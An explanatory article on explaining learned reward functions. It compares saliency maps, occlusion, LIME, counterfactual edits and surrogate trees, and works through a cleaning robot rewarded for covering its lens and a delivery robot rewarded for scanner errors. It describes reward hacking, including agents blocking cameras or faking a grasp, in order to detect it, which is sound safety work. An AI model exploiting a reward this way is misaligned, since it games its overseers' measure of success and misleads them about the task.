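# Local versus global explanations of learned reward functions

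## What it means to explain a learned reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number assigned by a rule called the reward function. A designer can write this rule in one line for chess, but nobody knows how to write it for driving considerately or answering a question well, so engineers train a model on human feedback or examples to assign the reward. That model, usually a neural network, is a learned reward function. When it scores text from a language model, it is usually called a reward model.

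Explaining a learned reward function means describing what it rewards, since the trained network does not come with such a description. Researchers have done this in two ways. A local explanation covers one input at a time, such as why a particular state scored 0.8. A global explanation is a single description, such as a decision tree or a list of weighted features, meant to hold for every input.

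A few terms recur throughout. Picture a robot in a maze. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, here the layout of the maze and the robot's place in it. The robot takes an action $a$ and finds itself in a next state $s'$, and the triple $(s,a,s')$ is a transition. A string of transitions is a trajectory. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives each transition a number, and the return of a trajectory is the sum

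$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The true reward $R$ is the score the designers intend, and $\hat R$ will stand for the learned one. Exploitation is behaviour that earns a lot of $\hat R$ and little of $R$.

### Learning a reward from data

The simplest way to learn a reward function is regression. Someone who has the true reward records many transitions, labels each with its score, and trains a network to reproduce the labels. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) does this for small mazes and Atari games. In practice, engineers don't have the true reward, so regression is mostly a test bed. It is an easy test because the labels are clean, and the learned reward is likely to be closer to the true one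 than anything fitted to noisy human judgements.

Inverse reinforcement learning observes an expert and infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. This requires an assumption about how the expert plans. Some algorithms assume the expert always acts optimally, while others assume the expert usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The method also requires a demonstration, which is hard for people to give when the robot has many joints and a body unlike their own.

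Pairwise preferences avoid that difficulty, because a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating scores from comparisons. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips and $\sigma_t$ is step $t$ of a clip, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

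$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat R(\sigma^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat R(\sigma^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat R(\sigma^2_t)}.$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over them. The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two totals. A gap of 1 predicts that the person picks the higher-scoring clip about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess predict results from rating gaps in the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious. They rescaled the network's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, because the comparisons do not determine where zero lies. The same formula is used to train reward models for language models,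 with whole responses in place of clips.

Any method of learning a reward function can produce a network that relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the true reward in the training data without causing it. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A reward learned from that driver might favour braking when the light is on, even though the light was never the reason to brake. Engineers cannot detect the mistake from the training data alone, because a reward based on the light and one based on the driver's actual reasons for braking both fit all of it.

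### Local and global explanation

The general definitions come from work on classifiers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls a model globally interpretable when a person can follow its whole logic to all its possible outcomes, and locally interpretable when a person can understand only the reasons for a single decision. Reinforcement learning researchers usually apply the terms to policies. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) says that a local explanation accounts for an agent's choice of action and a global one describes its whole policy. For a reward function, a local explanation accounts for the score of one state, transition, trajectory or response, and a global explanation accounts for the scores of all of them.

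With local explanations, a data scientist has to check each prediction separately, as Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) point out in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. A global explanation needs reading only once, but its usefulness depends on how well it approximates the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed explaining a small set of representative inputs to give a rough view of the whole model. The quality of that view depends on which inputs are chosen, and it could easily miss a fault that shows up only in rare states.

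### How the tools work

Gradient saliency asks which parts of an input the output is most sensitive to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced it for image classifiers by treating the network as if it were linear close to one image. For a reward function and an input $x_0$,

$$\hat R(x) \approx \hat R(x_0) + w \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial \hat R}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

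The saliency map shows $|w|$ for each pixel, so bright pixels are those where a tiny change moves the score most. It takes very little compute, since one backward pass through the network produces it. However, it describes only the effects of tiny changes, which are often unrealistic. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) notes that following the gradient tends to lead away from any image that could really occur.

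Occlusion makes a larger change and measures the result. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form, which for a reward is

$$S_p(x) = \hat R(x) - \hat R(x_{-p}),$$

where $x_{-p}$ is the input with part $p$ hidden or altered. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and watched the classifier. With the face of a Pomeranian covered and its ball still visible, the top label changed to "tennis ball". A grey square also adds edges and colour that were not there before, so Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small patch instead:

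$$x_{-(i,j)} = x \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(x) \odot M_{ij}.$$

Here $A(x)$ is a blurred copy of the frame, $M_{ij}$ is a soft-edged mask centred on pixel $(i,j)$, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain without removing it from the screen. The score was half the squared change in output, so it shows how much the patch matters but not whether blurring it raised or lowered the output.

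LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small linear model around one input. It first divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes many copies with random parts removed, runs the network on each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the parts to the resulting scores, giving copies close to the original more influence. In symbols, the explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

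$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(\hat R(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists which parts it kept, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of words. The method can catch spurious features. A classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out data, and LIME showed it leaning on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism group.

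The width $\sigma$ sets what counts as nearby, and the explanation can depend heavily on such choices. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that local approximations can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when a function has only one variable. The explanation can also depend on how the input is divided into parts. If a model classifies a photograph as "retro" because of its sepia tint, no list of present and absent patches can express the reason.

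A counterfactual edit changes the input on purpose to see whether the score follows. Wachter and colleagues had decisions about people in mind: an applicant earning £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Their method searches for the smallest edit that brings the score to a chosen target $y'$,

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_\lambda \; \lambda\bigl(\hat R(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x'),$$

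where $d$ measures the size of the edit and $\lambda$ grows until the score is close enough to the target. An unconstrained search can wander into nonsense. On a dataset of law students it returned fractional and negative values for race, a variable that could only be 0 or 1. An edit that leaves some feature alone also does not show the feature to be irrelevant, since each counterfactual picks out only some of the things the score depends on.

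Researchers can also write the edits by hand, as Michaud and colleagues did for learned rewards in the maze and Atari experiments described later. They recommend using saliency maps to form a guess about what the network computes and hand-made inputs to test that guess. Hand-made inputs take longer, and somebody has to think of them.

The last tool, the surrogate, is a simpler model that imitates the network, and it is the main route to a global explanation. Given a stock of inputs $D$ and a class $\mathcal{T}$ of readable models, such as small decision trees or short formulas, one looks for

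$$\arg\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; \sum_{x \in D} \bigl(\hat R(x) - T(x)\bigr)^2.$$

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to features, such as whether the distance to the goal is below 2, and gives one value at the end of each path. Deep branches are hard to fit because few recorded inputs reach them, so Bastani and colleagues generated new inputs that satisfy each branch's conditions and ran the original model on them to get labels. A formula might be a weighted sum, $T(x) = \sum_i w_i \phi_i(x)$, over named features $\phi_i$.

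Even then the tree is not unique. Among ten trees extracted from a single model of diabetes risk, using 20,000 samples for each split, an average of 67 percent of corresponding nodes matched between any two trees, compared with 25 percent for an older method. So before drawing conclusions from the question at the top of one surrogate tree, a reader should probably ask whether a second extraction would have put the same question there.

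### A tree fitted afterwards and a reward learned as a tree

The term "reward tree" can mean either a surrogate fitted to a finished neural network or the reward function itself. When the tree is a surrogate, the agent trains only on the network. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, used the second kind. They grew trees of about 20 leaves directly from preference labels and trained aircraft-handling agents on them. A separate section below covers this work.

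A surrogate model of a learned reward function may omit the function's faults. Michaud and colleagues worked on the network directly for this reason, arguing that a reward function may have failure modes that a simplified model does not capture. When the reward function is itself a tree, the reader inspects exactly what the agent maximises. The tree can still be wrong about what people want, and a reader can still overlook the error, but the error is there to be found in the tree. The disadvantage is that a small tree must provide the agent's entire reward, whereas a surrogate only has to describe the function that provides it.

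### Fidelity and the inputs behind it

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. It differs from accuracy because a surrogate that reproduces every mistake in a learned reward has perfect fidelity but may be a poor guide to the true reward. For models that output numbers, Bastani and colleagues measure fidelity by the average squared difference between the surrogate tree's predictions and the model's on held-out data. Fidelity varies considerably with the model being explained. On a dataset of student grades, their tree's error was 0.40 when it imitated a random forest and 4.27 when it imitated a neural network.

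Every fidelity figure applies to a particular set of inputs. LIME's fidelity is measured on altered copies of one input, and a surrogate's is measured on a test set. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature that matters globally may not matter for a given input, and vice versa. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if the explanation matches the model perfectly on every input. But reported figures are averages, and an average can look excellent while the surrogate tree is badly wrong about a handful of states.

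The few states where a surrogate disagrees with a learned reward function may be the ones that matter. Suppose a surrogate matches the network exactly on 9,999 of 10,000 recorded states, or 99.99 percent, but misses the last, to which the network wrongly assigns a reward of 50. An agent trained on the network seeks high reward, so if it finds that state and can return to it, it may spend most of its time there. The surrogate's fidelity on the states the new policy visits would then be close to zero. This can happen because a reward function shapes the policy that produces its inputs, whereas a classifier usually has no influence over the inputs it receives.

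### Why a reward is unlike other outputs

Multiplying a reward function by any positive constant leaves every optimal policy optimal, whereas doubling all of a medical model's risk estimates would affect its patients.

A less obvious change is equally harmless. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with zero at states where an episode ends, and replace the reward by

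$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses that gain when it leaves. Along a trajectory, the added terms are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on, and everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the order of the policies stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies in any environment. For a language model that writes one response to a prompt and gets one score, the formula reduces to adding a number that depends only on the prompt, which changes the scores but not the ranking of responses to each prompt.

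Shaping can obscure a simple reward. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) added shaping based on distance to the goal to a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at the goal square and 0 elsewhere. The plotted rewards became much harder to interpret, although the best behaviour stayed the same. They then searched over potentials for the simplest equivalent reward and recovered one close to the original. The search helped less with rewards learned from data, because some of the noise was real error that no potential could remove.

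The gradient of a shaped reward contains the gradient of $\Phi$, so a saliency map can highlight features that don't affect what an optimal agent does. A surrogate tree can likewise use most of its splits to fit $\Phi$. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that training on even unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories cannot rule out shaping, provided the potential is the same at every starting state. Those comparisons also don't constrain the reward at all on transitions the agent cannot reach.

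Conversely, a small change in reward can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose an agent can settle in either of two equally accessible states, with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, and every other state has a reward of 0. Swapping the two rewards would noticeably change hardly any measure of fidelity, but the agent would settle in the other state. Michaud and colleagues raise this problem with their own methods, noting that existing tools treat all changes in output as equally important, even though some changes in reward matter more than others.

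Equivalence helps only up to a point. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, as Jenner and Gleave observe, so two rewards with the same optimal policy may still train different agents in practice. Some other changes are harmless only in one environment. If an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, adding 1 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the average unchanged, but only while the odds stay equal. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward equivalent to the true one in the training environment may take any expected value wherever a new environment behaves differently.

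An alternative to explaining a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. This takes a lot of compute, and when the policy behaves badly, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. The reward may also be easier to understand than the policy, just as a passenger who knows that the driver is heading for the airport can predict the destination without being able to predict the turns. To warn of exploitation, though, an explanation has to identify inputs that a policy can reach and where the learned reward is high but the true reward is low. Saliency maps, edited inputs and surrogate trees all give some information about the learned reward's values, but it is unclear how much they reveal about behaviour. It is also unclear which kind of explanation, local or global, would let a reader predict before training where a policy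 will exploit the reward.

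## A worked example: one faulty reward explained five ways

A made-up case, small enough to check by hand, gives some idea of how much each kind of explanation reveals. Picture a cleaning robot whose state consists of two numbers. The dirt on the floor, $d$, runs from 0 (spotless) to 1 (filthy), and the brightness of the camera image, $b$, runs from 0 (black) to 1. The designers want a clean floor, so the true reward is $1-d$. Suppose that training has produced this instead:

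$$\hat R(d,b) = 1 - d + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[b<0.0001].$$

The last factor is 1 when $b$ is below 0.0001, which means something covers the lens, and 0 otherwise. The robot earns at most 1 per step with a clear lens, for a spotless floor, and at least 3 with a covered lens, however dirty the floor. We also assume that the robot cannot find dirt with its lens covered. A policy that maximises $\hat R$ will then sooner or later cover the lens and stop cleaning.

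*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot like this one that disables its vision so that it finds no messes. Real agents have done similar things. In a small grid environment in *MONA* (2025), an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and collect the reward more than once. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that put its manipulator between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

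The designers have 10,000 training states, in which $d$ and $b$ are uniform and independent. As expected, exactly one of these states has a covered lens, and its $d$ is 0.4. The sums below treat the dirt values as evenly spread. On these states the learned and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.995. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable stand-in for the true reward as one that correlates with it on the states and actions of some ordinary policy. The definition deliberately lets the two differ by any amount in states that policy rarely visits, such as those with a covered lens.

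### A formula and a tree

The simplest global explanation is the formula $T = 1-d$. A common measure of its fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the learned reward that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\hat R - T)^2}{\sum(\hat R - \bar R)^2},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average learned reward. The formula is exact in 9,999 states and off by 3 in the other, so the top sum is 9. The bottom sum is about 843, of which dirt contributes 833 and the covered state nearly all the rest. That gives an $R^2$ of about 0.989. Another sample of 10,000 states would have a 37 percent chance of containing no covered lens at all, and the formula would then score a perfect 1.

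A decision tree does no better. The usual fitting procedure, described in the guide *Decision Trees* from the software library scikit-learn, tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that reduces the squared error most, and then repeats the search within each piece. Suppose the designers allow eight leaves, with at least 20 states in each. The first split, at $d=0.5$, reduces the summed squared error by 625. The next two reduce it by about 78 each and the last four by about 10 each. A split on brightness could at best separate the 20 darkest states from the rest. Their average bonus is 3/20, or 0.15, so this would reduce the error by only about $20 \times 0.15^2 = 0.45$.

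All seven splits are therefore on dirt. The remaining error is about 22, of which 13 comes from treating each eighth of the dirt range as a single value and 9 from the covered state. The tree's $R^2$ is about 0.974. For a covered lens with $d=0.4$, the tree predicts 0.565, but the learned reward is 3.6. The exploit's only effect on the tree is to add 0.0024 to one leaf's prediction, which is the bonus of 3 averaged over 1,250 states.

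The minimum leaf size is meant to stop a tree from fitting noise, but a single state with an extremely high reward looks just like noise. If the designers kept the minimum at 20 and let the tree grow, brightness would first appear at the seventeenth leaf, as a bonus of 0.15 for dark images. With a minimum of 5, the starting value that scikit-learn suggests, it would appear at the ninth leaf as a bonus of 0.6. The ninth leaf would show the full bonus of 3 only with a minimum of 1. So a designer who saw brightness near the bottom of a larger tree might still dismiss it, because the bonus shown would be 5 or 20 times too small.

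### The gradient

At an ordinary state, with $d=0.4$ and $b=0.5$, the learned reward is 0.6 and its gradient is $(-1, 0)$. A little more dirt lowers the reward by the same amount, and a small change in light has no effect. The formula $1-d$ has the same slopes, so the local and global explanations agree. Both are right about this state and nearly every other state in the data, but neither reveals the exploit, so a designer who checked one against the other would be falsely reassured.

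The gradient at the covered state is still $(-1,0)$ because the bonus is constant below 0.0001, even though brightness accounts for 3 of the 3.6. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a simpler example of this problem, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part its gradient is 0, although $x$ produced the entire rise.

The standard fix is to average gradients along a path from a reference input to the input being explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, illustrates this with a curve that has risen by 0.993 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at its end. Averaging along the path recovers the full 0.993. This works because the curve rises gradually, whereas the robot's reward jumps and has a gradient of 0 on either side of the jump. A real network would probably have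 a steep slope instead, but if that slope were 0.0001 wide, there would be about a 2 percent chance that any of 100 evenly spaced points between $b=0.5$ and $b=0$ landed on it.

### Changing the brightness

Larger changes to the input can cross the jump. In the covered state, replacing $b$ by its average of 0.5 lowers the reward from 3.6 to 0.6, and the difference of 3 is the bonus. Replacing $d$ by its average changes the reward by only 0.1, so anyone who looked at this one state would see the fault at once.

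The same replacement in the other 9,999 states changes nothing. If the designers ranked the features by the average size of the change over all states, dirt would score 0.25 and brightness 0.0003. If they ranked by the largest change, brightness would come first, with 3 against 0.5 for dirt. They could do even less work by sorting the states by learned reward and looking at the top one, since no other state in the data scores above 1. That check works here only because the data happen to include a covered lens.

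A designer can also start from an ordinary state and set $b$ to 0, which raises the reward from 0.6 to 3.6. This works even if the data contain no covered state, but someone has to think of the edit. An automatic search for the smallest edit that brings the reward to 3 could easily fail if it followed the gradient, because the gradient points only along dirt. The search would end at $d=-2$, which is impossible because the amount of dirt can't be negative.

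The edit can also happen by luck. Explanation methods that remove a feature need some value to put in its place, and Sarpong and Commey list zero and the average among the common choices. For a camera, zero means black, so a designer whose software used zero would find the bonus from any ordinary state, while one whose software used the average would miss it. Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should always report this reference value, since changing it changes the question being answered.

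In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users find a flaw in a classifier that they don't already suspect. They planted artificial signals in the training data, confirmed that the models relied on them, and then tried three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, like a blurred background. The study tested classifiers rather than reward functions, but a designer who has never thought about the lens is in much the same position as those users.

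### A local linear fit

The fifth method fits a small linear model to altered copies of the ordinary state, in the manner of LIME. Suppose it draws 1,000 values of $b$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives every copy equal weight. Each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in the covered region, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or roughly 10 percent. In the other 90 percent of runs the fit gives brightness a slope of exactly 0.

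Even if one copy in 1,000 is covered, brightness gets a slope of only about $-0.018$, compared with $-1$ for dirt, and most people would conclude that brightness hardly matters. The designer would need about 30,000 samples to be 95 percent sure of getting at least one covered copy. The slope would still be tiny, because a straight line describes a jump poorly, so the designer would do better to look at the individual copies with the largest errors.

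Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits its own samples. This would give no warning in the 90 percent of runs without a hit, where the linear model fits every sample perfectly.

### The same tree on different states

Suppose the designers now train a policy on the faulty reward and record 10,000 states as it learns. In half of them the lens is covered, and in the other half brightness is uniform as before. Dirt is uniform in both halves.

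On these states the formula $1-d$ is off by 3 half the time, so its mean squared error is 4.5. The variance of the learned reward is about 2.33, which gives an $R^2$ of $1 - 4.5/2.33$, or about $-0.93$. $R^2$ can be negative, and predicting the average everywhere scores 0 (scikit-learn, *DecisionTreeRegressor*). The formula, which scored 0.989 before, now does worse than predicting the average, and the original tree scores about the same as the formula.

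Fidelity can also drop with real data, though usually by less. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of incomes, and measured how well a linear surrogate matched the network. The $R^2$ was about 0.65 within that range, 0.29 for the lowest incomes, and still near 0.65 for the highest, so leaving the training range does not always reduce fidelity.

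Refitting the eight-leaf tree on the new states gives a very different result. Splitting on brightness reduces the summed squared error by 22,500, while the best split on dirt still reduces it by only 625. The tree therefore splits first on whether the lens is covered, then divides each half by dirt, and reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.998. Anyone who read it would see that covering the lens raises the reward by about 3. The states have changed, but the reward function, the fitting procedure and the limit on leaves are the same as before.

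So the choice of inputs matters at least as much as the choice between a local and a global explanation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi et al., 2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that closely matches the original on a suitable region of inputs, but it is hard to know which region is suitable. In this example, the designers found the right one by training the policy, and by then they could have watched it cover the lens. Watching may not be enough to reveal a faulty reward in practice, since *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) describes a robot whose task success rose while it also learned to act on the wrong object.

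Brightness would have been at the top of the tree even if only about 70 in 10,000 states had a covered lens, rather than half. The designers could have added those states by hand before any training, perhaps as part of routinely testing every sensor at its extremes. That seems an easy precaution, but it depends on someone listing the extremes, and it would miss a bonus that required an unusual combination of ordinary values.

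### A harmless reward that looks worse

Now remove the bonus, so that the learned reward is simply $1-d$, and add potential shaping with $\Phi = 10b$ and a discount of 0.99. If $b'$ is the brightness in the next state, the reward becomes

$$\hat R = 1 - d + 9.9\,b' - 10\,b.$$

The gradient is $-1$ for dirt, $-10$ for current brightness and $9.9$ for the next brightness, so a saliency map would make brightness look about ten times as important as dirt. If $b$ and $b'$ vary independently in the recorded transitions, a tree also makes brightness look more important. Its best split on brightness reduces the error by 62,500, a hundred times as much as its best split on dirt, and an eight-leaf tree would use all seven splits on brightness, so dirt would not appear in it.

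Yet the optimal policy is still the one for $1-d$, cleaning the floor. A robot that starts at $b=0.5$ loses 5 from shaping if it covers the lens, and gets 4.95 back if it uncovers the lens on the next step. After discounting, it loses 0.0995 over the two steps, exactly what it would have lost by leaving the lens alone. The bonus of 3 is different because the robot collects it at every step without losing it later. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper that introduced potential shaping, also proved a converse, that any other kind of added term can make the best policy worse unless one assumes more about the environment.

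The tree's ranking depends on the inputs here too. If the lighting is steady, so that $b'$ equals $b$ in every recorded transition, the two brightness terms nearly cancel and leave only $-0.1b$. The tree then splits on dirt alone, while the gradient still ranks brightness first, so the local and global explanations disagree about a faultless reward. Jenner and Gleave's search for a simpler equivalent reward suits this case well, because a potential of $-10b$ cancels the added terms exactly.

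Brightness therefore comes first both in the refitted tree for the faulty reward and in the tree for the harmless shaped reward. To tell the two rewards apart, a designer has to compare the returns from whole courses of behaviour. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. Under the faulty reward, keeping the lens covered forever returns at least 300, while cleaning without covering the lens returns at most 100. Under the shaped reward, a robot that starts at $b=0.5$ has 5 subtracted from its return whether or not it covers the lens, and the rest of its return depends only on the state of the floor.

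## Checking a tree's feature ranking against per-state rankings

A designer who treated agreement between two explanations of the same reward as confirmation would have been wrong about the cleaning robot, because the formula and the gradient agreed and neither revealed the covered lens. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos still proposed checking one kind of explanation against the other in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), an early paper that directly compared local and global explanations of a reward. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.

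Michaud and colleagues describe work by Russell and Santos that they call the closest to their own. Russell and Santos fitted decision trees to a reward function. They used LIME's local linear fits to find the features that matter in a single state, and Gini importance to find those that matter across all states. They claimed that if the two rankings correlate well, people can trust the features as explanations of the reward. Michaud and colleagues report no results for this claim, so this section can examine only the reasoning behind it.

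*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) classes the method as one that explains using only features of the state and does not analyse causes. This matters most for Gini importance, which measures how well a feature predicts the reward in recorded data, not what would happen if the feature changed.

### Computing Gini importance

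When a tree predicts a number, each split reduces the variance of the scores within the resulting groups, and the Gini importance of a feature is its share of the total reduction. Suppose a split at node $t$ divides $n_t$ of the $N$ recorded states into a left group of $n_L$ and a right group of $n_R$. Then

$$\Delta_t = \frac{n_t}{N}\left(V_t - \frac{n_L}{n_t}V_L - \frac{n_R}{n_t}V_R\right), \qquad I_j = \frac{\sum_{t \text{ splits on } j}\Delta_t}{\sum_t \Delta_t},$$

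where $V$ is the variance of the learned reward in each group and $I_j$ is the importance of feature $j$. The name comes from trees that predict classes. Those use Gini impurity in place of variance, which is the chance that two random draws from a group belong to different classes.

Take a delivery robot whose learned reward depends on four yes-or-no features:

$$\hat R = 4a + 2u + p + 6e.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the parcel is at the right address, $u$ is 1 if it is undamaged, $p$ is 1 if it is punctual and $e$ is 1 if the scanner shows an error. The designers never meant to reward scanner errors, but a robot that can trigger one by tilting a parcel earns 6 without delivering anything, nearly as much as the 7 for a perfect delivery.

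The designers have 16,000 recorded states. Each of the eight combinations of address, damage and punctuality occurs in 2,000 of them, and the scanner shows an error in 4 of each 2,000. The variance of the learned reward is about 5.32. Splitting on the address gives two halves whose averages differ by 4, which removes $4^2/4 = 4$ from the variance. Splitting both halves on damage removes another 1, and splitting the four quarters on punctuality removes 0.25. Scanner errors have the largest weight, but they are so rare that splitting on them removes only $6^2 \times 0.002 \times 0.998 \approx 0.07$.

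Gini importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, so a designer looking for exploits needs to check that separately. A scanner error that subtracted 6 from the reward instead of adding 6 would have the same importance, but a robot would have no incentive to cause it.

### Correlating the two rankings

Suppose LIME makes its altered copies by switching each feature on or off at random, and the designers rank the features by the size of the fitted weights. Because this reward is a weighted sum, the fit recovers the weights 4, 2, 1 and 6 whichever state the designers start from.

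| Feature | Local weight | Gini importance | Local rank | Global rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right address | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Undamaged | 2 | 0.19 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Punctual | 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Scanner error | 6 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

A common way to compare two rankings is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and $-1$ for reversed ones. With $n$ features, no ties, and $d_j$ as the difference in rank for feature $j$, it is

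$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{4 \times 15} = -0.2.$$

Both rankings are correct, even though Russell and Santos's rule gives the designers no grounds to trust these explanations. Scanner errors explain little of the variation in the recorded states because they seldom happen, but they matter a great deal when they do. If the designers threw out both rankings, they would also lose the disagreement between them, which is their best clue, because a feature with a large weight and a tiny global importance is a natural place to look for an exploit.

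A high correlation would not have meant much either with so few features. Four features have only 24 possible orders, and 4 of those have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given order, so a random ranking would reach 0.8 one time in six.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Rescaling the local weights can raise the correlation in this example from $-0.2$ to 1 without changing the reward. Because features often come in different units, a designer may multiply each local weight by the feature's standard deviation in the recorded data. The weights then become 2, 1, 0.5 and about 0.27, which puts scanner errors last, as Gini importance does. For a weighted sum of independent features, the variance that the tree removes by splitting on a feature is the square of that feature's scaled weight, so the two rankings must match. The second ranking adds no information to the first, because both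 now depend on how often the scanner failed in the same 16,000 states.

The tree can also produce false agreement. If the designers require at least five states in each leaf, the tree splits on address, damage and punctuality and then stops, because each remaining group contains only four scanner errors. This tree reproduces about 98.6 percent of the variance and gives scanner errors an importance of 0. If the designers then run LIME on the tree instead of the original reward function, they get local weights of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The two rankings agree perfectly, but neither shows the fault. Michaud and colleagues do not specify whether Russell and Santos ran LIME on the tree or on the original reward function.

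This kind of omission led Michaud and colleagues to avoid simplified models. A larger tree would help, but it would be harder to read. Saulières describes the same trade-off in trees that imitate policies. In one experiment on a Mario game, deeper trees came closer to the original agent's performance but were harder to interpret.

Gini importance is a safer guide when the model is made of trees. *Explainable Multi-class Classification of the CAMH COVID-19 Mental Health Data* (2021) compares it with LIME on random forests and gradient-boosted trees, and treats soundness as something to evaluate for LIME but not for Gini importance. That is reasonable when the trees make the predictions. But when a tree only imitates a neural network, its Gini importance can misrepresent the network even if it describes the tree exactly.

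The check can still be useful. In the earlier example of the driver, the dashboard light comes on with every press of the brake, so the two features are identical in recorded data. A tree that imitates a reward for braking could split on the light instead and give it all the importance. If LIME varies the light and the brake separately and queries the original reward function, it will assign the importance to the brake. Here the disagreement reveals a real mistake in the tree, and the designers would be right to distrust the tree.

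Agreement between the two rankings is weaker evidence that they are sound if faulty rankings would often agree too. Suppose the designers expect a high correlation 90 percent of the time when both rankings are sound, and 80 percent when both miss a fault. Seeing a high correlation should then raise their confidence that the rankings are sound from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. That may make the explanations easier to work with, but agreement produced by training is presumably weaker evidence that they are right.

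### How often explanations disagree

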